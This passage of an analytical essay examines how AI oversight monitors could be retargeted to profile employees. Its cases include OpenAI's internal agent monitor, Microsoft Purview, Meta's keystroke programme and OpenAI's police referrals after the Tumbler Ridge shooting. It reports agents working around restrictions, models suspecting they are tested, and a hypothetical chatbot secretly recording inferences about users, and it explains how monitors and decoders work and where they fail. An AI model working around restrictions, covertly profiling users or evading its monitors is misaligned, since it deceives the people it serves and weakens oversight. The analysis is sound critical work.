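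All these tools make things up. The autoencoders often get the theme of a text right but the details wrong, such as naming a Korean king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more if it recurs across neighbouring tokens, and trust unprompted descriptions more than answers to a question. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian might give an answer that is merely plausible. Asking whether an employee plans to resign would be the same sort of leading question. Rewording a question moved the scores of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente's team trained by about 10% in either direction.

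*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) points out that an oracle's reply is a plain sentence with no sign of certainty. In tests with steered oracles, their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a different failure, in which fine-tuning leaves an oracle with a blind spot for a particular concept. A safety team can treat a doubtful answer as a lead and test it by rerunning the model under other conditions, but a manager can't test a doubtful answer about an employee that way.

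Autoencoders have seen limited use so far because they need so much compute. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 20,000-token session would produce ten million tokens of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) therefore called them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Spot checks take less compute. To measure how often Claude suspected it was being tested, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. Their comparison group included real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, and the descriptions showed such suspicion in fewer than 1% of the Claude.ai conversations. Researchers have thus already run activation decoders on real users' conversations, though to answer a question about the model.

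The pressure to use these monitors more widely is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a transcript monitor to read. By December, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although its interpretability team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

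### Rewriting the instruction

Prompted monitors are easier to redirect because they use the transcript itself. The left column below shows an invented instruction for overseeing an agent at work, and the right column shows the same instruction adapted to monitor the employee.

| Overseeing the agent | Profiling the user |
|---|---|
| Read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning. | Read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning. |
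| Is the agent planning to do anything the user did not ask for? | Is the user planning to leave the company? |
| Quote the passages that support your answer. | Quote the passages that support your answer. |
| If the answer is yes, alert the security team. | If the answer is yes, alert the personnel department. |

Pointing the monitor at people changes two lines of its instructions and leaves the surrounding software the same. A careful team would test the new instructions on sessions where it already knew the right answer, but the monitor would return verdicts even without that test.

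Some real instructions are already written as templates. To determine the assistant's revealed beliefs, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read a whole conversation and choose which value of an attribute the assistant had assumed. The attribute's name is a variable, so adapting the template to a new trait requires only the trait's name and a list of options.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early measurement of how much language models can infer about people from their writing. The researchers gave nine models 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, with a fixed instruction to infer eight attributes, including location, income, occupation and relationship status. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of their top three guesses up to 95%. They cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took about a 240th of the time.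 In one example, GPT-4 placed a commenter in Melbourne because the comment mentioned a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with that city. Commercial anonymisation software did not prevent such inferences, because it removes explicit personal details but leaves local phrases in place. Stripping names from transcripts before a monitor reads them would have the same weakness.

Newer results on chatbot conversations, such as Kimi K2.6's weak scores on PRISM, are far worse. The gap probably comes from how the datasets were built rather than from a decline in the models. Staab and colleagues took comments from forums where people tend to discuss their lives. Human readers labelled the traits from those comments, so every labelled trait had left clues that a human could find. PRISM's labels came from questionnaires, so a conversation may contain no clues to them. The 85% is therefore roughly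 the chance that a model finds what an attentive reader would find, while Kimi's scores show how little a single chat reveals about an arbitrary user. Months of one employee's work sessions would contain many more clues than one chat, though perhaps fewer personal ones than a Reddit profile.

The agent's reasoning can add personal data that the user never typed. Suppose an employee asks when unvested shares lapse, then asks for a list of open projects for a colleague. The agent might write in its chain of thought that the user seems to be preparing to resign, so the list should be complete. A monitor with the rewritten instruction could quote that passage as evidence, although it is only the agent's guess and might be wrong, since people also hand over projects before parental leave.

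Staab and colleagues describe a malicious chatbot that writes two replies at each turn, a public one for the user and a hidden one that records what it has inferred about them. A chain of thought that the operator can read and the user cannot could serve the same purpose as the hidden reply, even if nobody planned it. An operator can also prompt the model to guess. In one of their tests, Choi and colleagues began the model's answer with a sentence saying that the response would depend on the user's attribute, "which is", and measured how likely the model was to continue with each value. Neither study measures how often models make such guesses unprompted in their chain of thought during ordinary use.

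### What a monitor adds to an ordinary model

Anyone who holds the transcripts could give them to an ordinary language model and ask the same questions. In accuracy, at least, the monitor generally adds little to this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably score highly on all the tasks they used to evaluate their autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompting did well at detecting hallucinations without an oracle. A rewritten transcript monitor is itself an ordinary model with a different instruction. Profiling people from a model's internal numbers did not originate in safety research either. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations for Psychological Human-Centered NLP* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) reports that research that assesses people through their writing already relies mainly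 on hidden states.

Activation decoders have an advantage in a few situations. Like probes, they can help when the model will not state what it has inferred, as with the larger Llama model on gender. They can also help when the reader lacks part of the text. Pan and colleagues' decoder beat GPT-4 by 10.8 percentage points at uncovering hidden system prompts, but GPT-4 saw only the user's message and the reply. An operator who wrote the system prompt would not need a decoder to uncover it, but one who had deleted the conversation and kept the activations would benefit.

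A running monitor makes profiling people easier mainly for organisational reasons. It already covers every session it is set to watch, including those of people nobody suspects, and the company has already paid for the reading. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that labelling texts with language models becomes expensive at scale. For a 20,000-token session, a separate profiling run has to process all 20,000 tokens again. Adding a 30-token question to the existing monitor's instruction, with a 20-token answer, adds only 50 tokens, a four-hundredth as many. Workplace accounts are also already linked to names, whereas someone working from Reddit comments would still have to find out who wrote them.

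Monitoring everyone's sessions also means that most flags for a rare trait can be wrong, as with the probes in the previous section. A flag would be more likely to be right if someone ran an ordinary model on the sessions of one employee already known to be unhappy, because there was a reason to suspect that employee before the model ran.

A monitor with standing access to transcripts can read them without anyone requesting them or granting new permission. If someone added a line to its instruction, the change might not appear in a log designed, like Anthropic's, to record human access. Whether anyone would notice depends on who can edit the instruction and who reviews the edits.

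The alert channel sends the verdict to somebody who can act on it. An alert concerns one person and arrives while the session is still recent, through a system that its recipients associate with security incidents. A file of guesses about thousands of people is useful mostly for averages, and somebody has to decide to open it. Under the rewritten instruction above, the personnel department would receive a name, a "yes" and a few quotations chosen to support it, with no requirement to include passages that point the other way.

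## What happens to employees when their AI agents are monitored?

At OpenAI, a monitor reads nearly everything employees type to their coding agents, and safety and security staff see the sessions it flags. No employer is known to have used a monitor like this to investigate or assess its workers. But Microsoft already sells software that scores workers on their prompts, so an employer that wants to watch how people use AI does not need to repurpose a monitor.

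### What OpenAI's monitor reads and who sees it

The monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 covers the coding agents that its own staff use, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). It receives the full history of each conversation, including the employee's messages, the developer's instructions, the agent's replies and chain of thought, and every tool call (a command the agent sends to other software) and its output. Less than 0.1% of the traffic is unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups, and OpenAI is working to close that gap. An employee using the standard agents should therefore assume that every session is monitored.

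Within 30 minutes of a session ending, a language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) assigns it a category and a severity level, and alerts staff if something looks wrong. In five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because employees were deliberately testing the agents, and none reached the highest level. Members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident response and investigation teams reviewed the moderate cases. Assuming at least 20 million sessions, there was at most about one moderate alert for every 20,000.

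OpenAI's privacy argument depends on that filtering, since people see only the sessions that appear problematic. This protects most employees by reducing how many sessions colleagues read, but it doesn't restrict what colleagues do with a session once they have opened it. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in a session where the employee had also asked it to polish a CV, the reviewer needs to read the conversation to understand the deletion, and will see the CV too.

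The monitor flags behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. Checking for rule violations can catch people as well as agents. If an agent copies a restricted file because an employee told it to, it has followed the user's intent, but the employee has broken the rules. An alert about an agent can also lead back to whoever wrote its instructions. OpenAI found that the wording of a request could make its agents more likely to work around restrictions, and in one case it rewrote a developer prompt to fix this. That was a sensible repair, but a manager could also cite the finding in the prompt author's performance review.

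### The search for leakers

A month earlier, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to look for employees who leak to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

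A search like this can quickly produce a short list of suspects. Suppose an article contains three facts, and the documents behind them were open to 400, 60 and 25 people. If only four people could open all three documents, the security team has four suspects without having seen any messages to a journalist. If there was one leaker, at least three of the four are innocent, and all four might be if the leaker heard one of the facts in conversation.

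This tool is separate from the agent monitor. The report of it relies on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone. There is also no evidence that OpenAI has used the agent monitor or its alerts to look for leakers. But if the report is right, the company's security staff were willing to run a language model over their colleagues' messages, so there is demand for such searches.

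Nobody outside OpenAI knows what makes this ChatGPT "special". The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal agent that answers data-analysis questions in plain language and draws on Slack and Google Docs. It suggests that this agent could do the job. If that guess is correct, this would be scope creep in an office assistant, not in an oversight tool.

Agent sessions would be an obvious addition to a leak search because they are already stored as text, but they could make the results less reliable. An agent working with an employee's permissions may open dozens of files while looking for one, and an access log might record them all under the employee's name.

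### Products that score workers' prompts

Purview, Microsoft's data-security and compliance software for businesses, has two functions that an employer can use to monitor workers' use of AI. The descriptions here come from Microsoft's own documentation and notices, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

Microsoft's Insider Risk Management gives employees risk scores. One of its policy templates, "Risky AI usage", covers visits to generative AI websites, as well as prompts and responses containing sensitive information in Microsoft's Copilot assistants and in agents. To use it, the employer has to install a browser extension on the employee's device. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft added ChatGPT Enterprise to the coverage and said that an investigator who opens an alert sees the prompt and the response in a single thread.

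The score can change what an employee can do. Microsoft says its Adaptive Protection feature can use the AI indicators to assign someone a risk level, then apply matching controls on data sharing or access. The employer decides how much risk it will accept.

Other templates use personnel records. "Data leaks by risky users" can start scoring people after a poor performance review, a performance improvement notice or a change in job level. It can also respond to messages that might be threatening, harassing or discriminatory. Microsoft calls the personnel data "disgruntlement indicators" in its list of prerequisites. For the AI template, Microsoft recommends an optional link to personnel records so that the software can detect departing users. The personnel system already holds the departure date, so an employer with that link doesn't need to infer a departure from activations or chain of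 thought.

There is a security reason for this, since people sometimes take files when they leave. In these templates, data go from the personnel department to the security team. If the personnel department began using the risk scores in decisions about promotions or redundancies, the security product would become a management tool, much like a door system that becomes an attendance record.

The second function, Communication Compliance, lets reviewers read the prompts themselves. Microsoft's *Configure a communication compliance policy* covers Copilot in Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and several other programs. When a prompt matches a policy, the reviewer sees the sender and the full text, and can escalate, download or export it. A policy can use trained classifiers or keywords to find matches. Nothing technical would stop an employer from choosing "union" or "resignation" as a keyword, although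 the documentation does not suggest it.

Microsoft's documentation explains that an administrator can review everything by setting the review percentage to 100% and leaving the conditions blank. Microsoft suggests this for employers who want to "get a feel for how people in your organization are using Copilot", but warns that a large organisation might run out of storage. Microsoft's *Detect and manage risky interactions in AI apps* describes extending the function to other companies' AI tools for an additional usage-based charge.

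One of the classifiers, a jailbreak detector called Prompt Shield, comes close to this kind of reuse. Jailbreak detectors protect a model from its users, but in late 2024 Microsoft began adding this one to the default settings of its template for monitoring Copilot, where a match also sends an employee's prompt to a compliance reviewer. The classifier still checks whether a prompt is an attack, so Microsoft has not retargeted it in the strict sense. But because reviewers now see the matches, an employee who was testing the assistant's limits out of curiosity may have to explain the prompt to them.

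In 2025 Microsoft gave employers the option of using risky AI content as a "triggering event", which normally has to occur before an insider-risk policy starts evaluating someone. It announced the change to administrators and left them to decide whether to tell users. Koops's test for function creep depends on whether anyone acknowledges a transformation, and here the acknowledgement may never reach the people whose prompts the software scores.

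Purview also has safeguards. Insider Risk Management replaces names with pseudonyms by default, restricts access by role and keeps audit logs. In Communication Compliance, an investigator must have a specific role and be a named reviewer of the policy. These measures make casual snooping harder, but they do less against an employer that has decided to monitor its staff and appoints the reviewers itself.

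All of this describes only what the software can do, not how many employers use the AI templates or whether anyone has lost a job because of a prompt.

### Promises about purpose at Meta and on building sites

In April 2026, Meta introduced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites on its US employees' computers and takes occasional pictures of their screens. According to *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, Meta wanted examples of how people use computers so that it could train agents to do the same. The tool collects training data rather than overseeing a model, but its recordings would also be useful for judging how hard somebody works. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company would use the data only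 for training models and not for performance assessments. Employees had reason to care about this promise because Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce from 20 May.

More than 1,500 workers signed a petition against Meta's programme. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, cites a BBC report that by early June the company had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every exemption request.

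Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta paused the programme on 22 June because the whole company had been able to see sensitive data from it. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended.

There is no evidence that Meta broke its promise and used the recordings to assess anyone, but the control over who could see them failed. For an employee the difference may be small, because a manager who came across a recording could remember what was in it even if the policy hadn't changed.

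*Monitoring Employees' Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*, a University of Melbourne study by Ballot Jones, considers whether safety tools can end up being used for performance monitoring. It covers eight products, including two "smart caps" for construction workers. Wenco's SmartCap measures brain activity to detect fatigue and also collects location data. WakeCap tracks workers' activity and location to produce what its maker calls "profit-impacting" data. Ballot Jones argues that Wenco could probably produce profit data too, since both products gather data on workers in very similar settings.

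Another product, Intenseye, analyses footage from a workplace's existing cameras for hazards and awkward movements, including ones as slight as a change in wrist angle. The company tells customers that they may need to add occupational health and safety to the stated purposes of their cameras. Ballot Jones takes this as a sign that safety can be used to justify wider surveillance. At the least, it shows that a vendor expects customers to change the stated purpose of an existing system to fit a new tool.

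The study relies on public sources, mostly vendors' websites, and does not document an employer using any of these products to judge performance. Ballot Jones acknowledges that function creep would be difficult to establish. The study is therefore evidence that function creep is possible, and most usefully, it explains why such creep could go unnoticed. People regard safety tools as acceptable, even responsible, and so examine them less closely. They probably treat agent monitors the same way. An employee who objected to monitoring an agent that can delete company data would sound unreasonable, even if they objected only to what the company might later do with the transcripts.

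### What employers gain and workers risk

An agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, and employees don't report everything. OpenAI's monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, and others that would probably have gone unnoticed. Employers with confidential data also have good reason to check whether anyone has pasted customer records into a chatbot.

Workers can benefit from monitoring too. If an agent acting under an employee's account wipes a database, the session record can show that the employee never asked for it. But the employer holds that record, so it protects the employee only if they can obtain it.

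Monitoring AI agents can produce mistaken guesses about the workers who use them, and reporting those guesses as a risk score can hide the mistakes. Workers also lose some control over who learns what about them. For example, a person might ask an assistant to help word a sick leave request without expecting a compliance reviewer to read the draft.

Monitoring could expose whistleblowers, because preparing a complaint can look a lot like preparing a leak. In both cases, someone gathers internal documents, summarises them and sends the result to an outsider. A monitor that detects sensitive data leaving the company could flag either, and the alert would go to the organisation the complaint is about.

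In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the two sides described their conduct differently. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

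There is no evidence that the agent monitor or the leak-search tool played any part in this. But the researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. A monitor can add to that reluctance even if no one uses it to watch employees. An employee who knows that software reads every agent session, and who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information, might decide not to draft a safety objection there. Some may move their work to personal accounts or local setups, which the monitor doesn't cover. Fear that the monitor will be used on employees can therefore make it less effective at overseeing agents, which gives employers their own reason to rule out that use credibly.

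### What would count as evidence of retargeting

Proof that an oversight tool was used on an employee would have to connect that particular tool, or its records, to a question about the employee. Showing that the tool could be used this way, or that the employer is known to dislike leaks, is not enough. The table lists some findings that could make the connection, along with other explanations that an investigator would need to rule out.

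| Finding | What it would suggest | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's instructions include a question about the employee, such as whether they plan to leave | The company has retargeted the tool itself | Someone wrote it for a test and never ran it on real sessions |
| Personnel staff or leak investigators receive the monitor's alerts | The company uses its verdicts for a second purpose | They receive only cases in which an employee misused an agent |
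| Someone searched stored sessions by an employee's name, with no earlier alert | The company reuses the monitor's data | The employee asked for the records, or a court ordered the search |
| A dismissal letter quotes words that the employee typed only to an agent | A session influenced a personnel decision | An investigator found the words on the employee's laptop |

A dismissal letter is the evidence most likely to become public, because the employee has a copy and may take it to court. On its own, it is weak evidence that the company used the monitor, since the company could have found the words it quotes in several places. The order of events would help show whether the monitor was the source. If the monitor raised an alert about an agent and the company then opened a personnel investigation of the agent's user, with no other complaint against that person, the alert probably prompted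 the investigation. If the investigation came first and somebody then searched the logs, the company reused stored data but did not need the monitor.

Everything else in the table is inside the company. Employees who revealed it would be disclosing confidential information, and might face the kind of search that The Information described. So the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. It would be more reassuring if an outside auditor could see the history of changes to a monitor's instructions and the list of people who receive its alerts.

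## When should the findings of a misuse detector go to the police?

A detector's findings should go to the police when people who have read the conversation in context see a credible and imminent threat to someone's life. OpenAI had a rule much like this in June 2025, when it banned the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, and decided not to report her. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and says it would report the same account today. It is hard to settle how far a company should loosen its criteria, because people planning attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent users.

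### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. One of the victims' lawsuits alleges that the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Human reviewers then had to consider whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether the company should tell the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that the company had banned the account but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

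After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return did not catch it.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI discovered the second account after her name became public and passed it to the police.

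### How the criteria loosened

O'Leary wrote to Solomon on 26 February, two days after Solomon and other ministers questioned OpenAI. The letter's new promises were that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems raise a flag.

The change that mattered most for a case like Van Rootselaar's came earlier. O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its referral criteria. By the time of the letter, those criteria allowed for a user who never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack but may still be about to commit one. Under these criteria, OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account.

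If that timing is right, OpenAI had started revising its criteria before the shooting. The letter does not mention re-examining accounts that reviewers had banned but not reported under the old criteria. Those accounts would have been a sensible place to start, since reviewing them involves far fewer people than applying a looser rule to everyone, and all of them had already worried a reviewer.

On 28 April OpenAI published the full process in *Our commitment to community safety*. Besides classifiers, its automated tools include reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Reviewers can dismiss what these tools flag, ban the account or escalate the case. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates in more detail and rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural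 experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The central test had barely changed. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, an opinion article by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist, quotes the standard behind the original decision as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". But the evidence that could satisfy the test had changed. When a conversation contains no plan that a reviewer can point to, the reviewer has to predict what the person will do from the tone and pattern of their messages.

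Users can appeal a ban, and OpenAI says it reviews those appeals. The April statement doesn't describe a way to appeal a referral to the police. OpenAI can reverse a ban by restoring the account, but an appeal against a referral would help much less because the police would already have the user's name.

### The fight over the records

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in April. British Columbia announced in July that it would sue too, and said on 21 September that it had filed its case in California. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the claim. Other suits allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. OpenAI replied that it is "absolutely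 false" to say Lehane was involved (Claims Journal, 2026).

If the province's allegation is true, the detector and the reviewers both worked as intended, so looser criteria would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI would have needed a rule about who may overrule a reviewer, and a record of the reasons for doing so.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also been conducting an investigation connected with the shooting. The commissioner's office ordered OpenAI to produce documents for it, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The office announced the challenge on 27 October, according to OIPC's *Newsroom*, the office's list of releases. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that the investigation was still under way. Until the court rules, the office may have to assess OpenAI's handling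 of the account without some of the documents it wanted.

In California, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law as one reason to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs sealed. The Canadian Press reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected this as a "vague reference" on 3 December and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the logs. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had also relied on the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown the act applies to ChatGPT.

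The user who wrote these conversations is dead and the public interest in them is obvious, so the ruling is little guide to how a court would treat an ordinary user's chats. It does show that a company cannot promise that only the user, the reviewer and the police will see a conversation, because the conversation becomes evidence once someone sues over a decision about a flag.

### Scope creep, or the original purpose?

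Under Koops's test, function creep occurs when a system takes on a different kind of job without anyone properly acknowledging it. There is a good argument that this system has not done so. In June 2025, reviewers were already considering whether to tell the police, so referral was part of the process before the criteria changed. The tools still examine the same conversations for the same danger. On this view, calling the police completes the same job, because a ban alone does little to protect a school and may leave the company knowing less about the person it was worried about.

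The opposing argument is that a ban punishes something a user did on the service, while a referral concerns what the user may do elsewhere and goes to the police, who can search a home and make an arrest. Once reviewers no longer need a target, means or timing to refer someone, they are judging less whether the user misused ChatGPT and more whether the user is dangerous, which is a form of profiling.

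Public acknowledgement came late. Geist points out that so little was known about OpenAI's safety policies that Solomon had to call in executives to explain them. The outline has been public since April. If the public first learned of the earlier revision from O'Leary's letter, that revision is closer to scope creep than the April policy, even if the criteria are much the same.

For threats to life, "better execution" is the fairer description, because the purpose was there from the start and OpenAI changed only the evidence it required. The description would no longer be fair if referrals spread to other offences. In its October post about community safety, OpenAI said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories in support. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, found that one of the stories concerned a cyberstalking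 case in Florida. Stalkers often threaten violence, so the case may fit the policy. OpenAI has not published a count of referrals by type of offence, which would show whether other referrals fit it too.

The same post announced other responses to flagged conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Some limits will also apply to users OpenAI predicts are under 18. Steps short of a referral are useful because a reviewer who can only ban a user or call the police will handle many doubtful cases badly. These steps also mean that users face consequences on weaker evidence.

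### Requests from the authorities, and referrals to them

Police can also get chat data by requesting it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives figures for 2026 on three kinds of request. Non-content requests are legal orders, such as subpoenas, for details like a user's name, email address and payments. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced. In an emergency request, an agency asks for data to prevent a death or serious injury, and OpenAI decides whether to hand it over.

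| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Non-content and emergency requests to OpenAI nearly tripled from one half-year to the next, and content requests nearly doubled. The numbers are still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts. These figures exclude US national security requests, which companies may legally report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the same period was 0 to 249.

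OpenAI also refers cases to the police on its own initiative. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, which exceeds the number of content requests it had received in the previous six months. The referrals probably lead to more requests, since a referral gives the police grounds to seek a warrant for the rest of the conversations.

A judge has to agree that the police have grounds for a search warrant before they can serve it, whereas OpenAI's own staff decide whether the grounds for a referral are good enough. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets providers disclose messages, but does not clearly require them to, when they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

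The Stored Communications Act is part of that law. Corley decided only that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers ChatGPT. If higher courts held that it does not, ChatGPT users would lose the Act's protections, including its limits on voluntary disclosure. A US company's own policy might then be the main thing stopping it from reporting users over much less urgent matters.

### How many innocent people would a detector flag?

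Neither OpenAI's error rates nor the number of users planning attacks is public, so any calculation must rely on assumptions. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users in a year and that one in a million, or 500 people, is preparing a serious attack and leaves signs of it in conversation. Suppose also that the automated detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users.

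The probability that a flagged user is preparing an attack is

P = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of users preparing an attack (0.000001), s is the share of those that the detector catches (0.9), and f is the share of everyone else that it flags (0.001). The result is about 0.0009. The detector flags 450 attackers and about 500,000 other people, so only one flag in 1,100 is right, although the detector gives the correct answer for 99.9% of users.

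No company would send half a million names to the police, so the human review matters a great deal. Suppose that reviewers working to a strict standard refer 80% of the attackers who reach them and 1% of the innocent users, and that a looser standard raises those figures to 90% and 2%.

| | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers referred | 360 | 405 |
| Innocent users referred | 5,000 | 10,000 |
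| Share of referrals that are innocent | 93% | 96% |

Loosening the standard catches 45 more attackers and sends the police after 5,000 more innocent people, or about 111 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that trade-off if the police only made a discreet check and the check reliably stopped the attack, but they might not if the police searched homes or could do little about somebody who had not yet committed a crime.

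"Innocent" here means only that the person was not preparing an attack. The group would include novelists, students writing about school shootings, people venting about an ex-partner, and people in distress who need help, though not necessarily from the police.

OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in a quarter, a rate of about 800 a year. That is far below the 5,360 under the strict standard in this example, even though the company has at least as many users as the hundreds of millions assumed here. Its detectors or its reviewers must therefore be much more selective than the example assumes. That helps innocent users, but it risks missing real threats if reviewers achieve it by dismissing ambiguous cases, as they did in June 2025. The total doesn't show whether this is happening. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison, no outcomes, and no number of users or conversations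 from which the referrals came.

The other news story that OpenAI linked to describes what happened to one user after a referral. Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

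The case can't yet count as a success or a failure, because the referral may have prevented a murder or put a man in jail over things he would never have done. The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the investigators could not tell whether he was pressing for a plan or following the chatbot's suggestions. OpenAI has complained of selective quotation in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, where it says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times. A referral should therefore include both sides of the conversation, even though that discloses more of it.

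### A duty to warn, or a duty to publish?

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police, because it had worrying information and could have passed it on with almost no effort. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," though the outcome would have depended on what the police did next. The families also allege that the company was protecting its reputation. Whether or not that is true, a company has commercial reasons to avoid being known for reporting its customers, and the threat of liability would push it toward reporting them.

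The closest precedent is psychotherapists' duty to protect a person whom a patient has seriously threatened, which California's Supreme Court recognised in 1976. OpenAI moved to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in December 2026, arguing that it has no such duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The comparison is strained, because a therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and treats perhaps a few dozen people at a time, while OpenAI's reviewers judge strangers from text. The therapist's duty also depends on a victim whom somebody could identify and warn, whereas OpenAI's own referral criteria no longer require a named target. OpenAI is defending its legal freedom not to report, even though its policy reaches further than the therapist's duty in this respect.

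A duty enforced only through lawsuits would also penalize silence more heavily than mistaken reports. A company that stayed silent about an attacker could owe damages to dozens of families, while one that reported an innocent novelist would probably owe nothing unless the law gave the novelist a claim as well. The safest course for the company would be to report whenever in doubt, which in the example above means moving to the right-hand column and beyond.

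Geist argues that if regulation set the threshold for reports too low, it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose those users to "police investigations or worse". Such a rule would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because email services, messaging apps and cloud storage hold the same kinds of writing. Geist concedes that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, but would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Companies should have to publish their standards for escalating a case, along with annual totals of what they disclose to the authorities. If those standards then look too strict, the government can write uniform ones.

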